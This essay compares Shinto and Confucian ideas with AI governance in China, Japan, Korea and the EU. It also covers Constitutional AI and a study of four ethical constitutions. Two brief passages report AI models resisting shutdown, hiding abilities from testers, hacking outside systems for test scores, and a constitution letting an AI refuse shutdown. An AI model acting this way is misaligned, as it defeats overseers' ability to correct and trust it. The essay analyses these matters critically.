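Most of the 6-Pack comes from Joan Tronto, an American political theorist. Tronto divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, giving care, and seeing how the person receives it. These became the first four principles. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which a whole society arranges care on just and equal terms. This became the fifth principle, solidarity. Tang and Green added the sixth, symbiosis, which they describe as a deliberate step beyond Tronto's secular theory towards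 Shinto and indigenous ideas of place.

*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, presents the framework as a complement to existing alignment methods, which it calls indispensable. The framework launched publicly at a conference in Oxford in March 2026. RadicalxChange's *Civic AI launches at Oxford* (2026) names Tronto's care ethics and Tang's own political philosophy, Plurality, as the framework's foundations.

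The practical experience comes largely from Taiwan. Civic AI describes a case in which the government sent 200,000 text messages about investment scams that used fake videos of famous people. It then invited 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, to deliberate online at 44 tables. More than 85% supported the final package, and new rules passed within months. This is good evidence that citizens can help write rules for technology companies. It doesn't test whether a kami would stay within its limits, because the assembly set policy and had no such system to govern.

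The framework's researchers and the experience it draws on are partly independent, but its main concepts and academic home are hardly so. The engineering would change very little if the word "kami" were replaced with "local steward".

### Does Shinto make people accept robots?

Many writers claim that Japanese people welcome robots because Shinto has taught them to see spirits in objects. If that were true, a design based on kami might at least suit Japan. Psychologists have more often tested Japanese attitudes to robots than whether Shinto explains them.

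Christoph Bartneck, a robotics researcher then in the Netherlands, ran several early surveys with Japanese colleagues using the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire of 14 statements such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 24 Dutch people, 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands and 53 Japanese people. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues followed it the same year with a survey of six nationalities, *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots* (2005). They had expected the Japanese to be especially positive about robots, but found that they were not.

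The largest of these surveys covered 467 people from seven countries, about half of them from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo...*, reported these averages, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher numbers are more negative:

| Country | People (Aibo fans) | Interacting with robots | Robots' effect on society | Emotions and robots |
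|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 (37) | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 (29) | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 (81) | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 (13) | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 (41) | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 (24) | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 (5) | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans were the most comfortable interacting with robots. The Japanese were more comfortable than the Germans or Chinese, but not measurably different from the Americans, British or Dutch. On emotions, the Japanese had the most negative average, although only the gap between Japan and Germany approached statistical significance (p = 0.050).

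Fans of a robot dog don't represent any country well, and their share of the respondents ranged from about a quarter in Mexico to nearly two-thirds in the United States. A breakdown in the same article also contradicts these averages, since it gives both American fans and American non-fans a score above 1.49 for interaction. Small differences between countries therefore deserve little weight, but the survey is still evidence against the idea that the Japanese differ from everyone else.

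People's reported attitudes may also differ from their quick reactions. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) compared the academic staff of a Japanese and an American university. They used a questionnaire and a test that times how fast people sort words and pictures into pairs, assuming that people are faster when they already associate the two. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that something other than attitudes probably explains why Japan has so many robots, and they suggested economic structure and government policy among the possible explanations.

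Other results support the popular view that Japanese people are more accepting of robots. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn's *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* reports an online survey in which British people were more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people were, though young British people expected more from such robots. Results seem to depend on the kind of robot, the comparison country and the people surveyed.

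Even a clear national difference wouldn't show that Shinto had caused it. Japan also has a large robot industry and decades of comics with friendly robots. Bartneck and colleagues discussed earlier suggestions that the cause might be Buddhism or Confucianism. If three traditions can each explain the same doubtful fact, none of the explanations has much support. A better test would compare people within Japan who hold animist beliefs with those who don't, allowing for their experience of robots.

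In *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots in the United States and Japan*, Ikari and colleagues (2023) asked people in both countries about their religion-related values and their moral concern for robots. The two were related differently in each country, so it is risky to assume that religion affects everyone's attitudes in the same way.

How people behave may matter more than what they tell researchers. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus and colleagues (2025) had people in Japan and the United States play games in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit the partner's trust. Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, while the Japanese treated the two about equally. On the road, Americans might therefore be more likely than the Japanese to cut in front of a self-driving car instead of letting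 it merge. This is the best evidence here for a real cultural difference, but because the experiment compared countries, we can't separate the effect of Shinto from that of, say, a general habit of politeness.

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge and colleagues (2024) report that Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI, cared more about feeling connected to it, and were more willing to let it influence them. African Americans resembled both groups in some respects. Ge and colleagues attribute these differences to whether people see themselves as separate individuals or as part of their surroundings. Their Chinese participants might find a kami too restricted, since its makers want people to control it closely and to be able to give it up.

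Designers can learn from such findings whether people will use a system and which features will upset them. The findings matter more to Tang and Green than to most theorists, because the 6-Pack requires that the people affected have a say. But if every Japanese person felt guilty about cheating a machine and no American did, the machine's moral status would be the same in both countries. A survey also couldn't decide whether the water board should take on the neighbouring town, because even if it showed that most residents were in favour, somebody would still have to consider the families on the estate.

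### Robot priests and robot dogs

The two examples that journalists often use to illustrate Japan's supposed love of robots come from Buddhist temples, so they are odd examples of Shinto influence. In 2019 Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, an android that represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, and delivers a sermon on the *Heart Sutra*. At Kōfukuji, a temple in Chiba, a priest has held funerals for hundreds of Aibo robot dogs. Technicians then use parts from the dogs to repair others.

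*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared people who heard sermons from robots with people who heard them from humans, at a Buddhist temple and a Daoist one. Worshippers found the robots less credible, and those who heard them showed less religious commitment afterwards. The Aibo funerals are better evidence of attachment, but people in many countries grieve for things they have lived with, and an owner can want a funeral for a robot dog without believing that it had a spirit.

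The animist explanation also has promoters. Sabanovic (2014) describes critical studies which argue that continuing efforts, including the government's, helped present robots as a natural part of Japanese culture. Such a story helps sell robots, and it can lead buyers not to ask whether the people who will use the robots want them. If the manager of a care home in Osaka buys talking robots because Japanese people are supposed to like them, she may never ask the residents, some of whom would rather have another nurse.

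## What governments have taken from the traditions

The Japanese government has helped promote the idea that robots belong to the national culture, but its AI law contains nothing recognisably Shinto. East Asian governments can write tradition into law when they want to. Since July 2013 a Chinese statute on the rights of the elderly has required people who live apart from their ageing parents to visit or contact them often. On the day it took effect, a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months. The statute makes filial piety a binding duty, and anyone can see who owes it, to whom, and whether they have fulfilled it. No idea from the four traditions has become a duty of this kind in AI policy, though harmony has come close.

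### Harmony in China's rules

In June 2019 an expert committee linked to China's science ministry published eight principles for AI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, described them as the most official statement of the country's AI ethics up to that time. *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, renders the first principle as "Harmony and friendliness". Under that heading the committee wanted AI to promote "human-machine harmony", increase human well-being, conform to human values and respect human rights. The other seven principles concern fairness, sharing, privacy, safety and control, responsibility, cooperation and agile governance, and could also appear on an EU list.

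The committee returned to harmony in its Ethical Norms of 2021. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, finds several Confucian references in the norms, including a requirement that people exercise "self-reflection and self-discipline" at every stage of an AI system's life. This resembles Zengzi's daily self-examination. But an inspector couldn't tell whether an engineer had examined her conscience each evening, because her records would be the same either way.

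Di Toro also connects the official phrase "AI for good" with Mencius's view of human nature, though it could just as easily have come from the AI for Good conference, which the United Nations' telecommunications agency has run in Geneva since 2017. "People-centred", which appears in most Chinese documents on AI, has an older Chinese source. The *Guanzi*, an ancient work on statecraft, advises a would-be ruler to treat the people as the root, because a state is secure when its root is in order. This was advice about keeping power. Today's Chinese documents use the phrase in the same way that European ones use "human-centric".

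Later documents drop harmony between humans and machines. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for states to respect each other's sovereignty, share the technology and keep AI under human control, but it does not use the word "harmony". Nor does the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which proposes thirteen actions. In July 2026, several Chinese departments issued another plan for international cooperation, which covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source software, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

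In May 2026, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published ethics guidelines for companies and users that create no new rules. Jiang and Shi (2026) presented them as "a Chinese approach" in *China promotes human-centered AI governance*, an article in the state-run China Daily. SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists nine principles in its *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). They include human well-being, respect for life, fairness, privacy and human control, but not harmony. Their order of priority is more distinctive. National interest and social order come before individual well-being, as SESEC explains in *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*.

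The second document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced earlier versions in September. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"), presents it as a way of carrying out the 2023 initiative. The framework's preface and five principles deal with risk, cooperation and preventing loss of control, and mention neither harmony nor socialist values. TC260 describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. It attributes unreliable safety mechanisms partly to insufficient "safety alignment" during training. Both the concerns and the terms would be familiar to AI safety researchers outside China.

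The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies more directly than any of these texts. They require anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public to uphold core socialist values, and they forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or divide the country. The Communist Party adopted the core socialist values in 2012 as a list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The list includes harmony and friendliness, the two halves of the 2019 principle, so on paper both are already law for every public chatbot in China.

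In February 2024, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document on testing AI models that became the basis for a national standard. A company compiles at least 2,000 test questions, testers put a sample of at least 1,000 to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Under the heading of core socialist values, the document lists eight kinds of forbidden content, such as calls for subversion or secession, damage to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The questions test whether a model avoids this content, not whether it promotes harmony between people. Carnegie Endowment (2025), reviewing the previous version of the safety framework, calls the Party's focus on "information content risks" unwavering, even as Chinese experts pay more attention to other dangers.

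### Harmony and sameness

The Confucian idea of harmony was nearly the opposite of making answers uniform. In *Analects* 13.23, Confucius says that the gentleman seeks harmony and not sameness, while the petty man seeks sameness and not harmony. Di Toro relies on the philosopher Chenyang Li, who describes harmony as a continuing process in which people balance and reconcile their differences through "creative tension".

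The *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, uses soup to explain the difference between harmony and mere agreement. Duke Jing of Qi remarks that only one of his courtiers, Liang Qiuju, is in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replies that Liang merely agrees with him, approving whatever the duke approves. A cook makes soup from water, vinegar, salt, plums and fish, adding whatever the pot lacks, and nobody would want water seasoned with more water. In the same way, when a ruler approves of a flawed plan, a good minister points out the flaw so that the plan improves.

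Chinese leaders have used the word "harmony" differently. Hu Jintao, then president, promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004. Censors deleted posts that might disturb it, and internet users began to say that a missing post had been "harmonised". They also drew river crabs, because the Chinese for "river crab" sounds almost the same as the word for harmony. The joke expresses the main criticism of harmony as a political principle, which is that it makes censorship sound respectable.

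Li's distinction is a good defence of Confucius, since deleting objections leaves only agreement. But the classical texts defend criticism from fewer people than Yan Ying's soup analogy suggests. Yan Ying was a minister, speaking to the duke in person and helping him to rule. In *Analects* 16.2, Confucius says that when the Way prevails in the world, commoners do not debate affairs of state. Some readers take him to mean that commoners would have nothing to complain about, but a censor can take him to mean that they should keep quiet.

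Suppose a woman in a county town asks a chatbot why the maternity ward has closed, and whether officials made money from selling the land. A designer who followed Yan Ying would have the chatbot collect what the residents and the officials each say, point out inconsistencies, and help her write a firm but courteous letter to the county. A liberal designer would have it do the same and also help her publish the letter. For her, these two chatbots would differ much less from each other than from one that only repeats the county's statement.

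The Chinese tests push companies towards the last of these. To pass, a model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a second sample, which includes questions about China's political system and national image. It therefore has to give acceptable answers on those subjects, and the official answer is the safest, so the resulting chatbot behaves like Liang Qiuju. A government that took Analects 13.23 seriously could test for too much agreement by showing a model an official plan that contains a mistake and checking whether the model points it out.

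### Shared words and different decisions

Harmony attracts attention partly because many of the other principles on Chinese AI ethics lists are familiar. According to *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, three government-backed Chinese documents contain all five of the principles on which lists around the world converge, usually given as transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents also add inclusivity and openness. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, considers most Chinese principles to be shared with other countries, at least in theory, and only harmony to be unique to China.

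Borrowing explains some of the likeness. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, which examined articles on the messaging platform WeChat, found that about 67% of their authors cited American or European sources. The most cited set of principles was Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his science fiction, and the European Union's ethics guidelines were also popular. This is evidence that the Chinese debate is not conceptually independent, though it is not evidence against the debate's quality. Americans and Europeans have borrowed much less from China.

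Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the 2019 Chinese principles with the guidelines that a European expert group published the same year. They argue that fairness and privacy mean different things in the two texts, and that the Chinese committee tends to "promote" what the Europeans say companies "must" do. On fairness, for example, the Chinese committee wanted AI to narrow the gaps between regions as well as to remove bias. A hiring program that treated every applicant alike but helped only firms in Shanghai would avoid bias without narrowing those gaps. But the European group also wanted benefits to be distributed justly, so the difference is mostly one of emphasis. The choice between "promote" and "must" also made no legal difference, because neither text was binding.

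The difference in meaning changes some decisions about privacy but not others. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete a visitor's facial data, and a European court would probably have done the same. The rules for police differ more. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has forbidden police to scan everyone's face as they enter a railway station, except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping a terrorist attack. Even then, the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. China's law on personal information allows such cameras wherever public security requires them, provided that signs announce them, and does not require a judge's approval.

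The difference is harder to attribute to Confucianism. A ruling party that tolerates no rivals would want those cameras in any culture. South Korea, where Confucian habits remain strong in families and schools, imposes extra duties on AI that analyses faces for criminal investigations. The two countries share a tradition, so it can't by itself explain why their rules differ.

A more promising example is the Chinese internet regulator's December 2025 draft on companion chatbots, which would stop companies from offering elderly users a chatbot that imitates one of their relatives. European law concentrates on deception and on the exploitation of old people's weaknesses, so a widow who knew the voice wasn't her son's, and liked it anyway, could probably keep the chatbot. A Confucian could defend the Chinese ban even in her case, because her son owes her his company and an imitation makes it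 easier for him to stay away. Arguments from roles and from consent therefore lead to different conclusions here. But fear of telephone fraud would justify the ban just as well, so the draft shows only that a Confucian rule is possible.

Di Toro also notes that the European guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", whereas China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics refers to people-centred AI without claiming primacy for people. This difference could matter a great deal if machines ever had interests of their own. For now, Chinese standards bodies insist on human control as firmly as anyone, and no official has cited the omission as a reason to relax it.

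### Japan and South Korea

Japan's government published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. They rest on three values, human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and cover matters such as education, privacy, security, fair competition and accountability. They leave out an idea that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, had adopted two years earlier. The last article of its ethical guidelines required AI itself to follow the guidelines if it was to become a member of society, or something like one. That article treats a machine as a possible participant with duties, which is closer to Confucian robot ethics than to anything in European law.

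Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages research and use. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise those responsible, but the act contains no fines. That December, the cabinet adopted a basic plan to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and is much closer to the European model. It requires operators of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending to manage risks, explain results and keep people in charge. Korea's basic law on education names *hongik ingan*, "to benefit humanity broadly", a phrase from the country's founding myth, as the ideal that schools should serve, but the AI law does not give it a similar role. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence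 ethical principles*, a review of the country's principles after five years, treats such principles as universal and places Korea's among those that governments adopted around 2020.

| Law | Stated values | Binding duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Core socialist values | Keep forbidden content out of answers; use lawful training data; label synthetic media | Security assessment and registration before launch; warnings and suspension; fines under other laws |
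| Japan, AI Promotion Act (2025) | Innovation, with protection against misuse | Cooperate with government measures | Investigation and advice, no fines |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Human dignity, rights and national competitiveness | Tell users when they are dealing with AI; manage the risks of high-impact systems | Fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period of at least a year |
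| European Union, AI Act (2024) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Avoid banned uses; meet standards for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The three Asian laws differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the European one. A company selling the same tutoring chatbot in all three countries would need a risk file in Seoul, very little in Tokyo, and a bank of political test questions in Shanghai. The cities' shared Confucian past wouldn't help the company work out these requirements.

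### Confucius in speeches and at the Nishan Forum

Tradition plays a larger part in diplomacy. The State Council Information Office's *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023) sets out the foreign policy idea that also frames China's AI proposals, and has a chapter titled "Deep Roots in History and Cultural Traditions". On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by asking how humans should get along with machines that begin to think. The state broadcaster CCTV summarised his four recommendations in *从这场大会，读懂人工智能“时代之问”的中国答案* (2026) ("China's Answers to the Questions of the AI Age"). The third was mutual learning among civilisations. The fourth began with *hezhong gongji*, an old idiom for pulling together that contains the character for harmony, applied here to relations between governments.

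Another CCTV commentary described Xi's speech as full of "Eastern wisdom" and picked out three of his metaphors. Xi called AI an engine of growth, said its development should be a symphony and not a solo, and compared it to a horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day and must run steadily as well as fast. Only the horse is a particularly Eastern image, and the commentary compares laws and ethical rules to its reins. But a chapter of the *Zhuangzi* condemns the famous horse trainer Bo Le because his branding, bridles and drills killed more than half of his animals. Since the tradition supports both using reins and rejecting them, a government can use the image to present a policy but not to choose one. CCTV also reported that 29 countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a practical result that owed little to either view.

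Scholars and politicians discussed the traditions at greater length on 28 and 29 September 2026, at the Nishan Forum near Confucius's reputed birthplace in Shandong. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the forum in *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026). Xinhua describes the forum as an important platform for China's Global Civilization Initiative, so its report also publicises a government programme. Eduardo Daniel Oviedo, an Argentine scholar of international relations, saw connections between Confucian thought and several of China's foreign policies. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, raised concerns that don't depend on Confucian thought, including fragmented institutions, major countries moving in different directions, and too little work on safety.

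Dimitra Amarantidou, who teaches at Shandong University's institute for Confucian studies, said that Confucius "cannot answer the question" of how to regulate AI agents that turn rogue. She thinks he can help people ask other questions, such as what it means to be human, and that he reminds them to keep people at the centre because he connected humanity with *ren*.

Her question could lead to different decisions. Hospice managers who asked it might conclude that no agent should sit with the dying, however well engineers controlled it. Xinhua reports no such conclusion from the forum. The tradition also has more on rogue agents than Amarantidou suggested, since Xunzi described the ways a minister may defy his ruler. His account could help a developer decide what kind of disobedience to train out of a model, but it would not help a regulator find an agent that had already escaped. For that,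 Chinese officials have TC260's framework, published two weeks before the forum, which includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

China is still working towards a general AI law, and at least one proposal for it starts from a Chinese idea. In *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, into two parts. *Neng* is what a system can do, and *zhi* is how well it understands, explains and corrects what it does. Sun thinks that much of the danger comes from systems with high *neng* and low *zhi*, and that regulators should ask whether both suit the task, *shi*. Sun says the EU Act sorts systems mainly by field of use and effect on fundamental rights. He advises China against copying either this approach or the American policy of putting innovation first.

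One program might read chest X-rays quickly and accurately but be unable to explain its results. Another might handle only a few conditions but explain each finding and recognise cases it can't handle. A regulator who went by the field of use would start by putting both in the same class, while one who followed Sun would approve the second sooner and hold back the first. The difference might be smaller in practice, because European law also requires transparency and human oversight of medical systems, but Sun's starting point is different and a legislator could use it. The idea comes from the Chinese language more than from Chinese philosophy. Sun mentions the Confucian pair of knowledge and action in passing, but builds the argument on Aristotle, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who handles Chinese symbols without understanding them, and an American model of how beginners become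 experts.

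## Putting a tradition into a model and testing it

Chinese regulators test whether a chatbot keeps forbidden content out of its answers, but a chatbot can pass without a consistent moral outlook. The usual way to give it one, Confucian or otherwise, is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. This method starts from a constitution, a written set of principles used to train or steer a language model. A model criticises and rewrites draft answers according to those principles, and engineers then train a model on the rewritten answers.

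### From a passage to a trained model

A woman asks a chatbot how to ruin a co-worker's reputation because he has been spreading lies about her. A developer who wants a Confucian answer might turn to *Analects* 14.34, where someone asks Confucius about repaying injury with kindness. Confucius asks how one would then repay kindness. He advises repaying injury with *zhi* (uprightness) and kindness with kindness.

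The developer has already made one decision by choosing the *Analects*, since chapter 63 of the *Laozi* recommends what Confucius rejects here. The developer must then decide what "uprightness" means. Zhu Xi took it to mean strict impartiality towards the person one resents, which suggests that the chatbot should help the woman write a fair complaint to her manager. Other readers take it to mean frankness, in which case the chatbot could encourage her to tell the man what she thinks of him.

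The developer then writes a principle, perhaps that the model should help people who have been wronged to respond fairly and truthfully. This principle records the advice without the conversation it came from. In *Analects* 11.22, two disciples ask whether to act at once on what they have learned. Confucius tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, and tells Ran You to go ahead, because Zilu rushes in and Ran You hangs back. A constitution could include an instruction to suit advice to the person, but the model would still have to infer from a few lines of text whether the user tends to rush in or hang back.

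A long list of principles also needs cutting. *C3AI* (2025) describes a statistical method that reduced 185 principles to 14 by removing redundant and unstable ones. Principles about ethics and rights were much better at identifying the answers people preferred than principles about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity. A developer who kept only the principles that matched most raters' preferences might discard the ones that made a tradition distinctive.

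A critic model applies the constitution to a draft using what it has learned about Confucius, which may come largely from popular summaries. The surrounding instructions also add values. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026, not Tan and colleagues' similarly titled paper), the critic lists an answer's faults under one principle. A reviser then fixes them, but its instructions also require it to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short. With a Confucian constitution, the same process would produce brief refusals even where a Confucian teacher would have asked questions.

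Finally, engineers fine-tune the model on pairs of requests and revised answers. These pairs don't include the critiques, so the reasons for a revision appear in the training data only where the revised answer states them. If hundreds of these answers mention harmony, the model might learn little more than to use the word.

Developers can also give a model a constitution without training it on that constitution. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) have a model draft, evaluate, criticise and revise its answer within a single conversation. This made models follow a constitution more closely, even when its principles were quite unlike those they had learned in training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whichever constitution it receives, using a randomly chosen one for each training request. A company could then run the same model on Confucian principles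 in Seoul and on other principles in Oslo. But an operator could also quickly delete the Confucian principles, so they would give users little protection from a dishonest operator.

### Four Western constitutions in one small model

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether the choice of moral theory affects how well this training carries over to new situations. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to be helpful but gave it no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 92% of dangerous requests.

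Their four constitutions have ten articles each. The Consequentialist one judges acts by their results, and the Deontological one forbids certain acts whatever the results. The Virtuous one draws on the first four books of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The Subordinate one adapts Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, so the AI takes its goals from humans instead of setting its own.

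A much larger model, Hermes 3, revised the drafts over three rounds. When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the helpful model had listed more than 35, beginning with gossip and false accusations. After revision, all four versions refused. The Consequentialist answer mentioned pain and lost trust, the Deontological answer mentioned the co-worker's dignity, the Virtuous answer mentioned the model's own honesty, and the Subordinate answer mentioned the stability of the team.

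Del Pinal and colleagues trained three models for each constitution, using 1,000 examples per model. Half were ordinary helpful answers and half were answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered weapons, cybercrime, misinformation and other subjects for the broad models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow ones. The researchers removed anything about chemical or biological harm from the harassment examples, and misinformation from the illegal-acts examples, so that they could test each narrow model on a subject missing from its training examples.

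They then gave every model 240 dangerous requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage it judged harmful.

| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment training, all requests | Illegal-acts training, all requests | Harassment training, chemical and biological requests | Illegal-acts training, misinformation requests |
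|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Before this training, the model had given harmful answers to 97.6% of the chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of those about misinformation. Five hundred lessons about harassment therefore made it much safer on chemical and biological requests, which is the kind of extension Mencius would have hoped for. Del Pinal and colleagues call this effect emergent alignment. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general. Both effects may occur because a model learns to imitate many characters while it learns to predict text, and later training selects one of them.

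The safety ranking of the constitutions changed with the training data. The Virtuous model was safest after broad training, but the Consequentialist model was safest after harassment training. On misinformation, the two models were about equally safe after broad training, but after training on illegal acts the Consequentialist model gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the Virtuous one. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure an outlook's projectability (how well it carries over to unfamiliar cases) separately from its safety on familiar ones.

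Some of these changes in order may be due to chance. The significance tests treat five answers to the same request as independent, although a model that answers a request badly once will often do so again. If the answers to one request have a correlation of 0.7, then 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 316 independent ones (1,200/(1 + 4 × 0.7)). The 3.5-point gap between the Consequentialist and Virtuous models after harassment training would then be weak evidence of a real difference. The Subordinate models' poor results are more convincing because they were the least safe overall under all three kinds of training.

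### Whether the models acquired different outlooks

All four constitutions forbid helping someone make poison, so HarmBench can't show whether the models learned different ethical theories or just learned to be good. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked each model whether it would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics. The broad Consequentialist model took the utilitarian side on 82% of the statements about utilitarianism, up from 61% before training, and the deontological side on only 13% of those about deontology, down from 63%. The broad Deontological model stayed at 63% on deontology but fell to 16% on utilitarianism. The Deontological model trained only on harassment reached 96% on deontology.

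To compare the models, Del Pinal and colleagues calculate a constitution's "voice":

V = (change on the model's own theory) − (average change on the other three)

For the broad Consequentialist model, agreement rose by 21 points on utilitarianism and fell by 50, 21 and 13.3 on the other three, an average fall of 28.1, so V = 21 + 28.1 = 49.1. The broad Deontological model scored 20.4 and the Virtuous one −0.4. The Subordinate model's score of 16.7 is misleading. The model hedged so much that its agreement fell on everything, and its score is positive only because agreement fell less on deference than the average of the rest.

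The Virtuous model scored low because Mistral, before any constitutional training, already gave the virtuous response to 93% of the relevant statements, such as one about striving to be honest, courageous and compassionate. A Confucian model would have the same problem if testers asked it whether people should be humane and respect their parents, because nearly any chatbot would agree. The test would need statements that chatbots usually reject.

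Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an outlook carries over poorly to new cases if the model's pretraining text, from which it first learned to predict language, doesn't represent that outlook robustly. The model would then have no clear character to fall back on. They offer this as a guiding intuition and did not measure how well Mistral's pretraining text represented any of the four outlooks. Another, simpler explanation for the Subordinate models' poor results is that their constitution tells them to treat the user as the source of practical judgement, and the users in HarmBench want to do harm.

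If the hypothesis is right, a Confucian constitution should carry over better in a model trained on a lot of Chinese text. Comparing a Chinese model with a French or American one would be a poor test, since they differ in many other ways. Researchers could instead train several copies of one model on different amounts of Confucian writing, then give them all the same constitutional training. More Confucian writing might not help if half of it followed Mencius and the other half Xunzi. Del Pinal and colleagues similarly worry that engineers could create "a kind of ethical Frankenstein" by combining the best answers from different theories.

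The safest constitution in the broad test may also be the hardest to correct. Under the Virtuous constitution, the AI judges every instruction for itself, treats its own rational flourishing as its ultimate good, and refuses shutdown when the purpose is to humiliate it. HarmBench doesn't test how the AI responds to correction, because it includes no case in which developers want to change the model. A constitution based on *Analects* 4.18, on remonstrating with parents, would fall between the Virtuous and Subordinate ones, since the AI would object to a bad instruction but not resist correction. Such a constitution is therefore worth testing on more than harmful requests.

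### Chinese benchmarks and Confucian prompts

China has had benchmarks for models' values since *CValues* (2023), by researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University. They found that most Chinese models did well on safety but had considerable room to improve on responsibility. *C-VARC* (2025) collects Chinese value rules and sorts them into national, societal and personal levels, the same three the Communist Party uses for its twelve core socialist values. A model could follow all these rules of good citizenship without being especially Confucian.

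*CMoralEval* (2024) comes closer to the tradition. Its five classes of morality draw on both Confucian moral theory and modern culture, and its multiple-choice questions include clear cases of right and wrong as well as dilemmas. But choosing the right option is poor evidence of good conduct. Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian, held that someone who can explain filial piety but doesn't practise it does not yet know it. By his standard, a model that can explain why lying to a supplier is wrong, but then gives the supplier made-up past prices, would not count as knowing that it is wrong.

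Asking about family and friendship isn't enough to make a test East Asian. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) acknowledges that its English prompts and its word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, impose a mainly Western framing on its results.

*A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) shows that a model can be trained on Chinese norms. The researchers fine-tuned models over several rounds, with substantial gains in the first three, and tested them on ethical reasoning, emergencies and drug safety. However, modern Chinese medical ethics is not simply Confucian. A hospital would also still have to decide whether its chatbot should tell an elderly woman that she has cancer when her son has asked it not to.

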